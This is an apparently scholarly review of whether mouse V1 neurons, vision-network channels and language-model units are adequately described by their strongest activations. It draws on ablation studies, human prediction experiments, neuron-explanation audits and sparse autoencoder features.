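Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, looked for such alternatives directly. For each neuron, they generated 20 images that differed from one another as much as possible, while the twin's predicted response to each stayed at 85% or more of its response to the most exciting input $x^*$. In outline, they solved

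$$\max_{x_1,\dots,x_{20}} \; \sum_{i<j} \lVert x_i - x_j\rVert \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat r(x_i) \ge 0.85\,\hat r(x^*).$$

The 20 images looked alike for simulated simple cells, but for simulated complex cells the stripes were in different positions. Ding and colleagues scored how varied each neuron's images were, from 0 for an ideal simple cell to 1 for an ideal complex cell. The scores of the 10,228 mouse neurons were spread continuously between 0 and 1.

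They then showed the images to the mice. Across 500 neurons, the varied images evoked on average 75% of the response to the most exciting input, somewhat less than the 85% the twins had predicted. In a smaller test, only 18% of individual images fell significantly below the 85% level, but this overstates the prediction's accuracy, because a modest shortfall is hard to detect with 20 repeats. Ding and colleagues estimate that a typical image evoked between 64% and 73% of the response to the most exciting input.

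Their control images are the best evidence that one image is not enough to determine a neuron's response. The controls were random alterations of the most exciting input and natural patches that resembled it. Both sets were closer to that input, pixel by pixel, than any of the varied images were. With contrast fixed, the squared distance between an image $x$ and a pattern $k$ is $2 - 2k\cdot x$, so a neuron with a single filter $k$ must respond more to whichever image is closer to $k$. But the real neurons responded less to the closer images, with the altered images evoking only 55% as much activity as the varied ones and the natural patches 63%.

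Ding and colleagues chose neurons with varied images for most of these tests, which would exaggerate the effect for V1 as a whole. They report that the findings held when they repeated the work with neurons picked at random from the 79% that were reliable and well predicted. The mouse can also apparently see differences that don't affect a single neuron's response. A decoder using the activity of the V1 population could tell two of a neuron's varied images apart with a median accuracy of 80%, where guessing would give 50%.

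### Receptive fields in two parts

For many neurons, the images varied in one part of the receptive field and stayed the same in the other. Ding and colleagues call this bipartite invariance. In the fixed part, the neuron needs a particular pattern in a particular place, while in the variable part it responds well to almost any patch of a certain texture. The Bernstein Network's *How mice see* (2026) compares the fixed part to a face, where the mouth and nose have to be in the right arrangement, and the variable part to a bird's plumage, where any patch looks much like another.

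To test this description, the researchers built new images from it. When they filled the whole receptive field with random pieces of the neuron's best texture, the neurons responded only 31% as much as they did to the varied images. When the researchers kept the fixed part and changed only the texture beside it, the neurons responded 86% as much.

Both parts contributed to the response. Removing the fixed part from the most exciting input cut the response to 74%, and removing the variable part cut it to 33%. Versions in which both parts could shift, or in which they overlapped, worked less well. Electrode recordings gave similar scores to calcium imaging, and the scores did not depend on contamination in the electrode data. The pattern is therefore probably not an artefact of either method.

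The most exciting input for such a neuron contains both parts, but it can't show that one of them could be replaced by another piece of the same texture. Complex cells pose the same problem, except that here only part of the receptive field has the invariance.

Ding and colleagues think these neurons may help separate objects from their backgrounds. In about three quarters of the neurons, the variable part preferred finer detail than the fixed part. They ran more than a million crops from photographs of birds through the twins. For 51% of neurons, the outline of the bird matched the border between the two parts significantly better in the most activating crops than in random ones. In another test, they replaced the bird and the background with gratings. The most activating crop contained a boundary for 99% of the neurons, whereas most simulated simple and complex cells preferred a single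 grating.

These results make boundary detection a plausible use for the neurons' strongest responses. They are weaker evidence about the rest of the neurons' firing, because both tests were limited to the top of the response range and neither used a living animal. In a search of 41 million crops of natural images, only about 1 in 17,000 reached 85% of the predicted response to the most exciting input.

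The 85% requirement would also miss our third neuron's second pattern. Pattern B evokes only half the maximum response, so all 20 images would be versions of A. Lowering the requirement to 50% would include B, but also many images that only slightly resemble A. For a neuron with one linear filter, an image could then consist mostly of unrelated material, with a similarity of 0.5 to the filter and 0.87 to something else. It would be hard to tell whether an image contains a second pattern that drives the neuron or is just a poor match to the first. Ding and colleagues have given a much fuller account of what drives these neurons strongly, but studying intermediate responses requires other methods.

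They also looked for the wiring behind the invariance in the MICrONS dataset, which combines recordings from one mouse's V1 with an electron-microscope reconstruction of the connections between its neurons. Among 706 connected pairs, the receiving neuron tended to have more varied images than the sending one. This fits Hubel and Wiesel's idea that cells build up tolerance by combining less tolerant inputs. But the average increase was 0.16 on the 0-to-1 scale, only slightly larger than the 0.14 in pairs that ran close together without connecting, and the analysis included only 19 sending neurons.

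### From mice to monkeys

Neurons with one simple filter may be unusually hard to find in mouse V1. In *Heterogeneous orientation tuning in the primary visual cortex of mice*, Fu, Pierzchlewicz and colleagues noticed that the complex shapes in mouse neurons' most exciting inputs implied different orientation preferences in different parts of the receptive field. They tested this with small patches of drifting grating and found such differences. Rust and Movshon recommend a similar procedure, in which an optimized image supplies the hypothesis and a simple stimulus tests it. The differences set mouse neurons apart from primate neurons, which have Gabor-like receptive fields, so two-part receptive fields may not be as common in monkeys.

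Some evidence from monkeys also suggests that predicting a neuron's peak response and predicting the rest of its responses are separate problems. In *Self-Attention-Based Contextual Modulation Improves Neural System Identification*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained networks to predict the responses of about 600 V1 neurons in two macaques, one shown 34,000 natural images and the other 49,000. Information from within the receptive field mattered most for predicting responses overall, but the networks needed information from the surrounding area to predict the strongest ones. For one neuron, a network that used only the receptive field had the better overall correlation but largely missed the peak. A network that also used the surrounding area captured the peak much better, but its other predictions were noisier.

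On average, fewer than 0.5% of the images evoked more than half of a neuron's peak response. That agrees with Tang's count, from a set of images at least fifteen times as large. Because so few images evoke a response near the peak, a network can predict most of a neuron's responses quite well and still be wrong about which images the neuron prefers.

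## How much of an artificial unit's effect comes from its strongest activations?

Several of the obstacles to studying V1 disappear in an artificial network. Researchers can read every unit's activation on every image, whereas recordings from V1 can miss small or quiet neurons. After training, the same image normally produces exactly the same activation every time, so there is no noise to average out. Researchers often know which images the network learned from. They can also delete a unit and rerun the network on the same images, but they can't rerun an animal's visual processing exactly with one neuron removed.

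Researchers can know a network's dataset without fully knowing its natural inputs. Most work on image networks uses ImageNet, which has the same number of test photographs for each of its 1,000 classes. In ordinary use, some of those classes would appear far more often than others.

Even silent units are easier to investigate in artificial networks than in brains. Researchers can delete the units and check whether the network still performs as well, but physiologists have no such test for "dark neurons". In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) found a vision transformer (a network that treats an image as a grid of patches) in which every unit they examined in the last block stayed near zero on all their test images. When they deleted the whole layer, the network classified images as accurately as before.

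### Which units get shown

Sampling bias can return when researchers choose which units to show. GoogLeNet, an older image classifier that many of these studies use, has about seven thousand units. A paper has room for a few dozen, and researchers may be tempted to pick the ones whose images make sense.

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) compared GoogLeNet units chosen for being easy to interpret with units chosen at random, to check whether the choice of units matters. People predicted the responses of the hand-picked units slightly better, but the difference was not significant. This is reassuring, although the study was small and tested only extreme responses.

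Even random selection of units involves choices. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, picked a layer at random and then a unit within it, because later layers tend to have more units and would otherwise dominate the sample. They found that how well people could predict units' responses differed little between nine networks but considerably between units of the same network, so a handful of units is a poor guide to the rest.

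### Removing each channel of ResNet-50

Oikarinen and Weng measured how much the strongest activations matter in ResNet-50, which classifies ImageNet photographs. It is a convolutional network, meaning that it slides many small filters across its input, and a channel is the output of one filter at every position. They set each channel to zero in turn, ran ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs through the network, and recorded how its predictions changed. They defined the impact of channel $k$ on image $x$ as

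$$I_k(x) = \frac12\left(\frac{c(x)-c_{\sim k}(x)}{\sum_j c(x_j)} \;-\; \frac{L(x)-L_{\sim k}(x)}{\sum_j L(x_j)}\right).$$

Here $c(x)$ is 1 if the network classifies the image correctly and 0 otherwise. $L(x)$ is the loss, which is high when the network gives the correct class a low probability. The subscript $\sim k$ marks the same quantities without the channel, and the sums run over all the images. Impact is positive when the channel helps.

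Next they ranked the $n$ images by how strongly they activate the channel, averaged over all positions. Top Impact is the share of the channel's total effect that comes from the top fraction $\beta$ of images:

$$TI_k(\beta) = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{\beta n} |I_k(x_{(i)})|}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} |I_k(x_{(i)})|}.$$

If every image mattered equally, the top 10% would account for 10% of the effect. These are the averages across channels, from the network's first layer to its last block:

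| Images included | First layer | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 | All channels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.03% (15 images) | 0.05% | 0.08% | 0.11% | 0.27% | 0.32% | 0.26% |
| Top 0.2% (100 images) | 0.3% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 1.4% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| Top 2% | 2.7% | 3.5% | 4.2% | 8.7% | 13.6% | 10.2% |
| Top 10% | 12% | 15% | 17% | 28% | 39% | 31% |
| Top 50% | 55% | 59% | 62% | 77% | 85% | 77% |

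Oikarinen and Weng conclude that describing only the strongest activations is not enough. Two earlier methods for labelling units automatically, MILAN and CLIP-Dissect, used the top 15 and the top 100 images respectively, which account for 0.26% and 1.5% of the average channel's effect.

But the same table shows that strong activations individually matter more than weak ones. An image in the top 0.2% has almost eight times the effect of an average image. It has about 17 times the effect of an image in the bottom half, or about 32 times in the last block. The top images account for little of the total effect because there are so few of them.

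A simple model gives similar numbers. Suppose a channel's activations follow an exponential distribution, and removing the channel has an effect proportional to its activation. The top fraction $\beta$ of images then accounts for $\beta(1+\ln\tfrac1\beta)$ of the effect. For the five rows of the table, this formula gives 0.27%, 1.4%, 9.8%, 33% and 85%, while the measured averages are 0.26%, 1.5%, 10.2%, 31% and 77%. The exponential shape is an assumption, but its skewness is close to what Gondur and colleagues found in a middle layer of the same type of network. The results therefore look roughly as they would if a channel's effect were proportional to its activation, with no special role for the strongest activations.

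### What Top Impact leaves out

Top Impact uses absolute values, so it counts harmful and helpful effects alike. Suppose that deleting a channel worsens the network's predictions by 1 unit on each of its top 100 images. On the other 49,900, deletion worsens predictions by 0.1 on half and improves them by 0.1 on the rest. The top 100 images then account for only 2% of the absolute effect but all of the channel's net benefit. Describing the channel as a detector of whatever is in those 100 images would explain why it is useful but miss most of its effect on the output. A channel with effects of the same sizes that helped on every image would have the same Top Impact.

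Replacing the activation with zero is also debatable. If a channel is usually somewhat active, later layers may depend on that background level, so setting it to zero could disturb the network even on images unrelated to the channel's preferred stimulus. In the exponential model, replacing the activation with its average instead raises the share of the top 0.2% only slightly, from 1.4% to 1.7%. The share of the top half falls from 85% to 53%, because images that leave the channel inactive now count as departures from the average. Real channels may behave differently, but the objection to using zero doesn't obviously strengthen the case for focusing on the preferred stimulus.

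The ranking could also hide strong local activations, because it uses each channel's average over all positions. If a channel responds strongly to a small bird in one corner of a photograph, its average is low and the photograph might rank in the middle. Some of the effect outside the top 10% could therefore come from strong local responses.

Oikarinen and Weng removed channels one at a time from a single network. In *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) ran a rougher check on networks that recognize scenes. They divided activations into five ranges, masked one range at a time and counted how many predictions changed. Masking the lowest range changed 9.7% of predictions, and masking each of the others changed between 11.6% and 13.8%. They conclude that the whole spectrum of activations affects the network's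 decisions.

Masking only the top 0.5% of activations changed 12.9% of predictions. Masking the entire second-lowest range changed just as many, though that range presumably contains far more activations. As in ResNet-50, the strongest activations have more effect individually, but the rest still have a large effect together.

### Snow at the top, dogs lower down

A label based on a unit's top images would also describe its weaker activations if those came from fainter versions of the same thing. To test whether they do, Oikarinen and Weng divided a channel's activations into eight equal ranges between zero and its maximum and plotted which ImageNet classes appeared in each range.

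"Birds" would be a fair summary of channel 140 in the last block of ResNet-50, which responds to birds throughout most of its range, though to different kinds at different levels. Channel 136 responds most strongly to snow and skiing, but its lower activations come from dog-like animals. Examining only the top images would miss these animals, much as searching for the best image missed the second pattern of the imaginary neuron described earlier.

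The dogs and the snow may be related, since photographs of sled dogs contain both. Rust and Movshon's advice about natural images applies here. To find out which part of the picture activates the channel, one would have to remove the snow from the dog photographs or put other animals in the snow.

Oikarinen and Weng's remedy is to describe each channel as a weighted sum of concepts, which they call a linear explanation:

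$$\hat a(x) = \sum_i w_i\, P(c_i \mid x).$$

$P(c_i \mid x)$ is the probability that image $x$ contains concept $c_i$. This probability comes either from ImageNet's labels or from a second network that matches images to words. The procedure chooses up to ten concepts and their weights to predict the channel's activation on all the images, including those that activate it weakly. The explanation for channel 136 begins with 2.78 × snowmobile, 2.60 × ski and 1.97 × sled.

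They tested these explanations on 10,000 images not used for fitting. For channels in the last block of ResNet-50, the better version's predictions had an average correlation of 0.38 with the real activations, compared with 0.09 to 0.19 for three older methods. The older methods gave each channel only one label, while the linear explanations averaged almost five concepts, so some of the gain may come from length. Length is unlikely to explain all of the gain, because in one vision transformer, linear explanations averaged fewer than two concepts and still scored 0.35, compared with 0.17 for the older method tested there.

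A correlation of 0.38 still means that the explanation accounts for only about 14% of the variance in activation, and here nobody can blame noise. A stricter test replaced a channel's activations with the predicted ones and measured how well this preserved the network's loss on each image:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{\sum_x |L_{\text{predicted}}(x) - L(x)|}{\sum_x |L_{\text{mean}}(x) - L(x)|}.$$

$L_{\text{mean}}$ is the loss when the channel is fixed at its average. A score of 1 means the predictions are perfect, and 0 means they are no better than using the average. The linear explanations scored 0.07, and the best older method scored 0.02. Oikarinen and Weng suspect that units are hard to explain largely because many have no simple description. If so, understanding such units requires looking beyond their top images, but even that will not make it easy.

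### A separate label for each range

La Rosa and colleagues take a different approach, giving each range of activation a label of its own. They start with photographs in which people have outlined and named every object, surface and colour. For each unit, they collect all its non-zero activations at every position and use a clustering algorithm to sort them into five ranges. For each range, they search for the combination of up to three concepts, such as "street AND NOT car", that best matches where those activations occur. The score is

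$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|M \cap S|}{|M \cup S|},$$

where $M$ is the area with activations in that range and $S$ is the area that fits the description. It is 1 if the two areas coincide and 0 if they do not touch.

The lowest activations were not selective for much. In a sample of 128 units from ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, 93% of the lowest ranges received labels such as "black or blue or grey", compared with 37% of the second-lowest ranges and almost none of the top three. La Rosa and colleagues found the same kind of label throughout untrained networks, so it is what the search returns when activations are random.

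This partly supports the preferred-stimulus view, because there is little to describe at the bottom of the range. Still, masking the lowest activations changed almost a tenth of predictions, so an activation can affect the output without representing anything recognizable. Activations in the middle of the range are harder for the view to explain, because they are selective but a label based on the top images does not cover them. One unit responded to windmills, closets and amusement parks at different activation levels. Other units became steadily more specific as activation rose. For example, one responded to streets in general at low activations and to streets in particular settings at higher ones.

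La Rosa and colleagues judged by eye whether each unit's labels were related, and found that about 85% of units had unrelated labels somewhere in their activation range. An earlier study that looked only at the top range found 31%. La Rosa and colleagues warn that these judgements are subjective. The default colour labels could also have inflated the count, and checking five labels per unit gives more chances to find a mismatch than checking one.

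Some of a unit's apparent selectivity at lower activation levels may be a side effect of position. La Rosa and colleagues noticed that lower activations often surround the object that produces the highest ones. Neighbouring positions in a convolutional network receive overlapping parts of the image, so a unit that responds to cars will also respond weakly just beside a car, in an area labelled "road". The unit could then seem selective for roads when it is only responding to the nearby car.

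The labels fit loosely in any case. The average overlap score was 0.09 in the highest range, between 0.10 and 0.15 in the three below it, and 0.27 in the lowest. The lowest range scored higher largely because labels such as "black or blue or grey" cover much of every photograph. A full description can contain fifteen concepts per unit, which Oikarinen and Weng consider hard to understand.

### Can people predict activations from the strongest images?

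Borowski and colleagues tested whether seeing a unit's top images helps people predict what else will activate it. They showed participants nine images that strongly activated a GoogLeNet unit and nine that activated it least, then asked which of two new photographs would activate the unit strongly. Participants were right 82% of the time when the examples were optimized images and 92% of the time when they were ordinary photographs. They also answered faster with the photographs. Without any examples, they did little better than guessing.

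So the images that activate a unit most strongly contain information about it, and photographs are more informative than images from activation maximization. But Borowski and colleagues deliberately made the task easy by drawing the two new photographs from opposite extremes of the unit's range. They cautioned that people might do less well with less extreme photographs.

*How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) tested whether people understand which part of an image matters to a unit. Participants saw two copies of a strongly activating photograph, each partly covered by a square patch. The patch was placed where it reduced the activation most in one copy and least in the other, and participants had to choose the copy that still activated the unit more. They were right 60% of the time without seeing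 any examples of what activates the unit, probably because a unit often responds to the main object in a photograph. Examples of any kind raised this only to between 66% and 68%. Optimized images had no clear advantage, although one argument for them is that they isolate the features that cause a response.

In the 2023 study, Zimmermann and colleagues first ran the easy task on 767 randomly chosen units in nine networks, and people who saw natural examples were right about 80% of the time. They then repeated the experiment on two of the networks with less extreme test photographs, from around the 99th, 95th or 85th percentile of each unit's activations, while still taking the examples from the very top. Accuracy fell sharply even at the 99th percentile, and was close to chance there when the examples were optimized images. Units that people understood well in the easy task did not reliably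 remain easy in the harder ones.

Part of the drop is unavoidable, because the two test photographs differ less in activation and are harder to tell apart. Zimmermann and colleagues considered whether the task might also have become unfair because the strongest activations formed a separate group with a different meaning. The distribution of activations had a single peak and tapered smoothly, so they concluded that the examples and the test photographs probably reflected the same behaviour. But a smooth distribution does not guarantee this, because it can still have one peak if many dog photographs produce moderate activations and a few snow photographs produce high ones. In that case, the drop might be evidence that what activates a unit changes as activation decreases.

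They also checked whether units that respond to few images are easier to understand, as the sparse-coding defence of preferred stimuli might suggest. They found no meaningful relationship between a unit's sparseness and how well people predicted its responses.

*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) shows that even the easy task overstates what people learn from the top images. Its control condition replaced the strongest examples with photographs from the exact middle of each unit's ranking, which should reveal almost nothing about the unit's preferences. Participants still scored 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer, because they could use the least activating examples to rule out the wrong answer. ResNet-50 led the transformer by 83% to 80% in the 2023 study, but subtracting these baselines puts the transformer ahead.

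### Are optimized images processed like photographs?

People may find optimized images less helpful partly because the network itself processes them differently. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, tested this on the output units of GoogLeNet, each of which stands for one class, such as a type of cat. They generated an image that maximized each output unit, fed it back into the network, and compared the activity it produced in every earlier layer with the activity produced by photographs of the same class. With $\rho$ as the correlation between two patterns of activity, their score was in effect

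$$\frac{\rho(\text{optimized, same-class photo}) - \rho(\text{photos of different classes})}{\rho(\text{photos of the same class}) - \rho(\text{photos of different classes})}.$$

A score of 1 means that the optimized cat image resembles a photograph of a cat as closely as two cat photographs resemble each other. A score of 0 means that it resembles one no more than a photograph of a pizza does. The scores were close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. The optimized image produces the right output, but largely through different units from the ones that photographs activate.

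We should expect some difference between optimized images and photographs in the earliest layers, since optimized images have odd colours and textures. Geirhos and colleagues accept this, but argue that if the images are good explanations, the difference should disappear by the middle layers, where units respond to parts of objects. They tested only one method of making images, and only the output units of one network. Their result is still a good reason not to treat an optimized image as a photograph with the irrelevant details removed. They recommend using such images to suggest hypotheses, not to confirm them.

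They also asked how much anyone could infer from the extremes in principle. Suppose we know exactly which image activates a unit most and which activates it least, along with both activations, $f_{\max}$ and $f_{\min}$. Always guessing the midpoint for other images can never be wrong by more than

$$\frac{f_{\max} - f_{\min}}{2}.$$

Geirhos and colleagues proved that, for neural networks in general, no method that uses the two extremes can guarantee a smaller worst-case error. No such method can even guarantee a correct prediction of whether a new image's activation will be closer to the maximum or the minimum.

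Two units that each respond to an image of two pixels, with brightness between 0 and 1, show why:

$$f(x_1,x_2) = 0.9x_1 + 0.1x_2, \qquad g(x_1,x_2) = 0.1x_1 + 0.9x_2.$$

$f$ and $g$ both reach their maximum of 1 when the two pixels are white and their minimum of 0 when the two are black, but when only the first pixel is white, $f$ is 0.9 and $g$ is 0.1. These are linear filters, for which the preferred stimulus was supposed to be enough to describe the unit. With total contrast fixed, as in the earlier calculations, the best image is the filter itself, so the two units would have different best images. Here each pixel has its own limit instead, and the best image shows only which weights are positive.

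The theorem concerns worst-case guarantees, and trained networks are not worst cases. People in the experiments did learn something from seeing several extreme images. A guarantee is also possible if we know enough about the unit beforehand, for example that its activation can change only slightly between similar images. The theorem is best understood as a limit on what can be proved from extreme images alone. Experiments are still needed to show how useful top images are for a particular network.

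### What newer vision studies test

Work since 2025 has paid more attention to how researchers check their labels. Perhaps the most common check is to show people a unit's top images and ask whether the label fits. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) points out that this measures only recall, the share of strongly activating images that contain the labelled concept. A unit that responds only to Dalmatians would pass with the label "animal", because every top image contains an animal.

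CoSy, an automatic test from Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024), would catch that mistake. It generates pictures from the label and checks whether they activate the unit more than random photographs do, and most generated animals would not be Dalmatians. But it would miss the opposite mistake. The label "snow" would probably score well for channel 136, because pictures of snow do activate it, and the test would not reveal that dogs activate it too. Comparing predicted and real activations over all images can expose both errors.

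Linear explanations have held up well in newer tests. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) had crowdworkers evaluate five of the best methods for describing units in vision networks, and linear explanations came first by a sizeable margin. But newer methods often still start from a unit's strongest activations. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) adds a step to verify each proposed concept, but it draws those concepts from images that consistently produce high activation.

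Researchers have also studied features that a second network, a sparse autoencoder, extracts from the combined activity of a network's units. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) had a language model describe each feature from five of its top ten images. The model then predicted the feature's activation in each part of the other five images and of five random ones. This is a better test than asking whether a label fits the top images, but it includes moderate activations only by chance. They found that several standard measures of how interpretable features are did not correlate with the resulting scores or with one another.

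Colin and colleagues asked people to click on the place in a new photograph where a feature would be active, instead of using the two-choice task. People first saw an optimized image and nine photographs that strongly activated the feature, with heat maps of where it was active. The researchers chose features by how much they contributed to the network's predictions, which avoids selecting for attractive examples, though they left out features that were active on more than 10% of image patches. On a scale where chance is 50, people's scores for the six vision transformers ranged from 71 to 86. Features with more localized activity tended to be easier.

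In a separate task, people described each feature in words and rated their confidence. They were most confident about the features of DINOv2, a widely used general-purpose model, but DINOv2 had the lowest score in the clicking task and the least agreement between people's descriptions.

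## What do explanations built from top examples miss in language models?

The top examples for a unit in a language model are short texts. People and other language models can read them easily, so researchers have been able to label hundreds of thousands of units. How much we can trust those labels depends on which texts the researchers searched for top examples and which texts they used to test the labels.

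### Naming a unit and scoring the name

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, automated the whole procedure at OpenAI. They ran 50,000 texts through GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) and kept the 20 that activated each unit most. They gave GPT-4 these texts, with the unit's activation on each token (a word or piece of a word), and had it write a short explanation. A language model given only the explanation then predicted the unit's activation on each token of test texts. The explanation's score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

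Atkinson and Feucht (2024) report in *Automated Interpretability* that GPT-4 wrote better explanations from top examples than from random texts. Random texts also made poor tests because most units are rarely active, so a small sample contains little activity to predict. Bills and colleagues therefore also reported scores on a mixture of top examples and random texts.

Such a mixture can make a poor explanation look good. Suppose a unit is run on a million texts. Its activation is 10 on 1,000 questions about songs, 4 on 9,000 sentences that begin with a date, and 0 on everything else, including 99,000 questions about other subjects. Its top examples are all questions about songs, so one person labels it "questions about songs" and another labels it "questions". Both labels miss the dates, and the second is also far too broad. The correlations below assume that each label predicts full activation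 for texts that fit it and none for the rest.

| Test texts | "Questions about songs" | "Questions" |
|---|---|---|
| Half top examples, half random | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Equal parts strong, moderate and inactive | 0.92 | 0.82 |
| Random, in natural proportions | 0.64 | 0.04 |

Both labels fit every top example, so the top examples alone cannot show that either label is wrong. The half-and-half test mainly measures whether a label separates texts that activate the unit strongly from texts that don't activate it at all. When texts appear in their natural proportions, "questions" fails because 99 in every 100 questions don't activate the unit. "Questions about songs" still scores 0.64, even though it covers only a tenth of the texts that activate the unit, because correlation gives extra weight to large activations.

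The real scores were mostly low even on the easier test. In the tenth layer of GPT-2 XL, the average score on top and random texts was 0.147. OpenAI reported that just over 1,000 of the 307,200 units had explanations scoring at least 0.8, which it took to mean that those explanations accounted for most of the units' top-activating behaviour.

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) audited the best-scoring 0.6% of units, treating each explanation as a claim about when its unit would be active. Precision was 0.64, so about a third of the predicted activations did not occur. Recall was 0.50, so the explanations missed half of the actual activations. Interventions on the units also gave no evidence that they had the causal role their explanations suggested.

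### One unit, three subjects

Two years before Bills and colleagues' study, *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) showed that a unit's apparent meaning can depend on the texts one searches. It examined the last layer of BERT, an early language model from Google. Among questions from the website Quora, those that most activated unit 221 were about the meaning of songs. In passages from Wikipedia, the top sentences described historical events and began with a date. In novels, they described characters taking things out of pockets and briefcases.

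To see how common this was, the researchers looked for patterns in sets of ten top sentences from four collections of text, mixed with sets of ten random sentences. They didn't know which sets were which. Two people independently found a pattern in 80% of the sets of top sentences, compared with 14% of the random sets. On average, a unit had 2.5 different patterns across the four collections.

The researchers also chose random directions in the layer's activity, each a weighted mixture of all 768 units. Two people found patterns in 82% of the top sentences for these directions, about the same as for the units. A clear theme among a unit's top examples is therefore weak evidence that the model uses that unit to represent the theme.

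Bolukbasi and colleagues traced the effect partly to how BERT represents sentences. Sentences with similar meanings produce similar activity, so the sentences farthest along any direction tend to be close together and share a subject. Each collection of sentences also occupies its own region of the activity space, so the group found farthest along a direction changes with the collection. People's readiness to see patterns also contributed. One annotator reported almost three times as many patterns per set as another.

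Pooling all the texts would not necessarily solve the problem. For 62% of the pairs of collections, a unit's top ten sentences from one collection all activated it more strongly than any sentence from the other. A search of the two combined would then return only those ten, and a reader would see a consistent theme and nothing from the other collection.

Some meanings did hold more widely. Within one collection, the word became steadily more or less frequent as the unit's activation rose in 23% to 30% of unit-word pairs. Under 2% of pairs showed such a trend in all four collections, but that is still far more than expected by chance.

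### Activation ranges

If different subjects activate a unit to different degrees, one could label parts of its range separately, as La Rosa and colleagues did for vision networks. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, tried this in language models with texts that people had already sorted by topic. For each topic $c$, they calculated the mean $\mu_c$ and standard deviation $\sigma_c$ of a unit's activations, and assigned the topic the range

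$$[\mu_c - 2.5\,\sigma_c,\;\; \mu_c + 2.5\,\sigma_c].$$

The activations for a topic were roughly Gaussian, so the range covers nearly 99% of them. It is centred on the unit's typical activation for the topic and may lie well below the unit's maximum. For example, one unit in Llama-3.2-3B was mainly associated with technology news. Stories near the middle of its range were about microchips and processors, while those near the top mixed technology with business, such as subscription plans for Wi-Fi. A label based on the top examples would have overstated how strongly the unit was usually associated with business.

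Haider and colleagues then tried to make a model fail at one topic without affecting the others. They chose the 30% of units in a late layer of Llama that responded most to the topic, or 50% in GPT-2. In one condition, they set these units to zero for every text. In the other, they set a unit to zero only when its activation fell within the topic's range. The table shows how far accuracy fell, in percentage points.

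| Model and texts | Target topic, whole unit | Target topic, range only | Other topics, whole unit | Other topics, range only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, news | 87.1 | 84.9 | 15.5 | 6.3 |
| GPT-2, encyclopedia | 81.0 | 78.2 | 15.4 | 1.5 |
| Llama, news | 93.4 | 93.5 | 66.0 | 48.4 |
| Llama, encyclopedia | 99.2 | 98.6 | 91.2 | 66.3 |

Intervening on the range removed the target topic almost as well as intervening on whole units. It did less damage elsewhere and less harm to Llama's general ability to predict text. In the news experiment, intervening on the range raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 7.0 to 8.0, while intervening on whole units raised it to 12.8.

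In Llama, though, the other topics still lost between 48 and 66 points, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that topics have ranges that overlap little. If two topics have equally wide Gaussian distributions with means one standard deviation apart, 93% of the second topic's activations fall within the first topic's range. At two standard deviations, 69% do, and at three, 31%. The means therefore have to be far apart before most of the second topic's activations fall outside the first topic's range. Some of the advantage may also come from changing fewer activations. The experiment is decent evidence that activation level carries information about topic, but it doesn't show that each topic has its own range.

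### Do sparse autoencoder features escape the objection?

One response to units with several meanings is to look for better units. A sparse autoencoder, which grew out of sparse coding, rewrites a layer's activity $\mathbf{x}$ as

$$\mathbf{x} \approx \mathbf{b} + \sum_i f_i\,\mathbf{d}_i,$$

where $\mathbf{b}$ is a constant, each $\mathbf{d}_i$ is a fixed direction and $f_i$ is the activation of feature $i$, which is zero most of the time. Researchers hope that each feature has a single meaning, so that a label based on its top examples would hold throughout its range.

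*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) tested this on a small language model with one layer of 512 units, which it decomposed into 4,096 features. One feature responded to Arabic script. Only 0.13% of the training tokens were Arabic, but they made up 81% of the tokens that activated the feature. That share was 98% when the activation was above 5, but only 25% when the feature was barely active.

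The label was therefore wrong for three quarters of the weakest activations, which had nothing to do with Arabic script. The remaining 25% is still about 190 times the base rate, so a weak activation is good evidence that a token may be Arabic.

Bricken and colleagues suggest that weak activations may stop matching a feature's label because the autoencoder has learned a direction at a slight angle to the right one. If the learned direction is tilted 12° towards a second, unrelated feature, a strength of 10 in that second feature produces an activation of about 2 in the learned one (10 × sin 12° ≈ 2.1). The strongest activations would still come from the intended meaning, but many weak ones would come from the second feature.

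The weak activations matter less for this model's output. The model has only one layer, so a feature's effect on the next-token prediction is roughly proportional to its activation, and most of the Arabic feature's total activation came from Arabic text. Removing the feature made Arabic tokens harder to predict, both when it was strongly active and when it was about half as active. Bricken and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has a conclusive argument that strong activations have larger effects in deeper models. They also chose this feature because it was easy to test.

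For a broader check, one of the researchers rated features and ordinary units without knowing which were which. The samples came from 11 equal intervals between zero and the maximum activation, because many units appear to have one meaning at high activations and several at lower ones. The median rating was 12 for feature intervals and 0 for ordinary units, with anything above 8 counted as quite interpretable. Samples from higher intervals fitted the features' labels better than samples from lower ones.

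Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) found the same thing at a larger scale in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. They extracted features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic, and rated how well the texts fitted the labels of some of them. The fit worsened as activation weakened. In the published ratings, the labels seemed dependable only above roughly a third of the maximum activation, and only a small fraction of activations were that strong. The fit would also worsen at weak activations if activation strength measured the model's confidence, as Barlow proposed for biological neurons, so a poor fit doesn't by itself prove that a feature has a second meaning.

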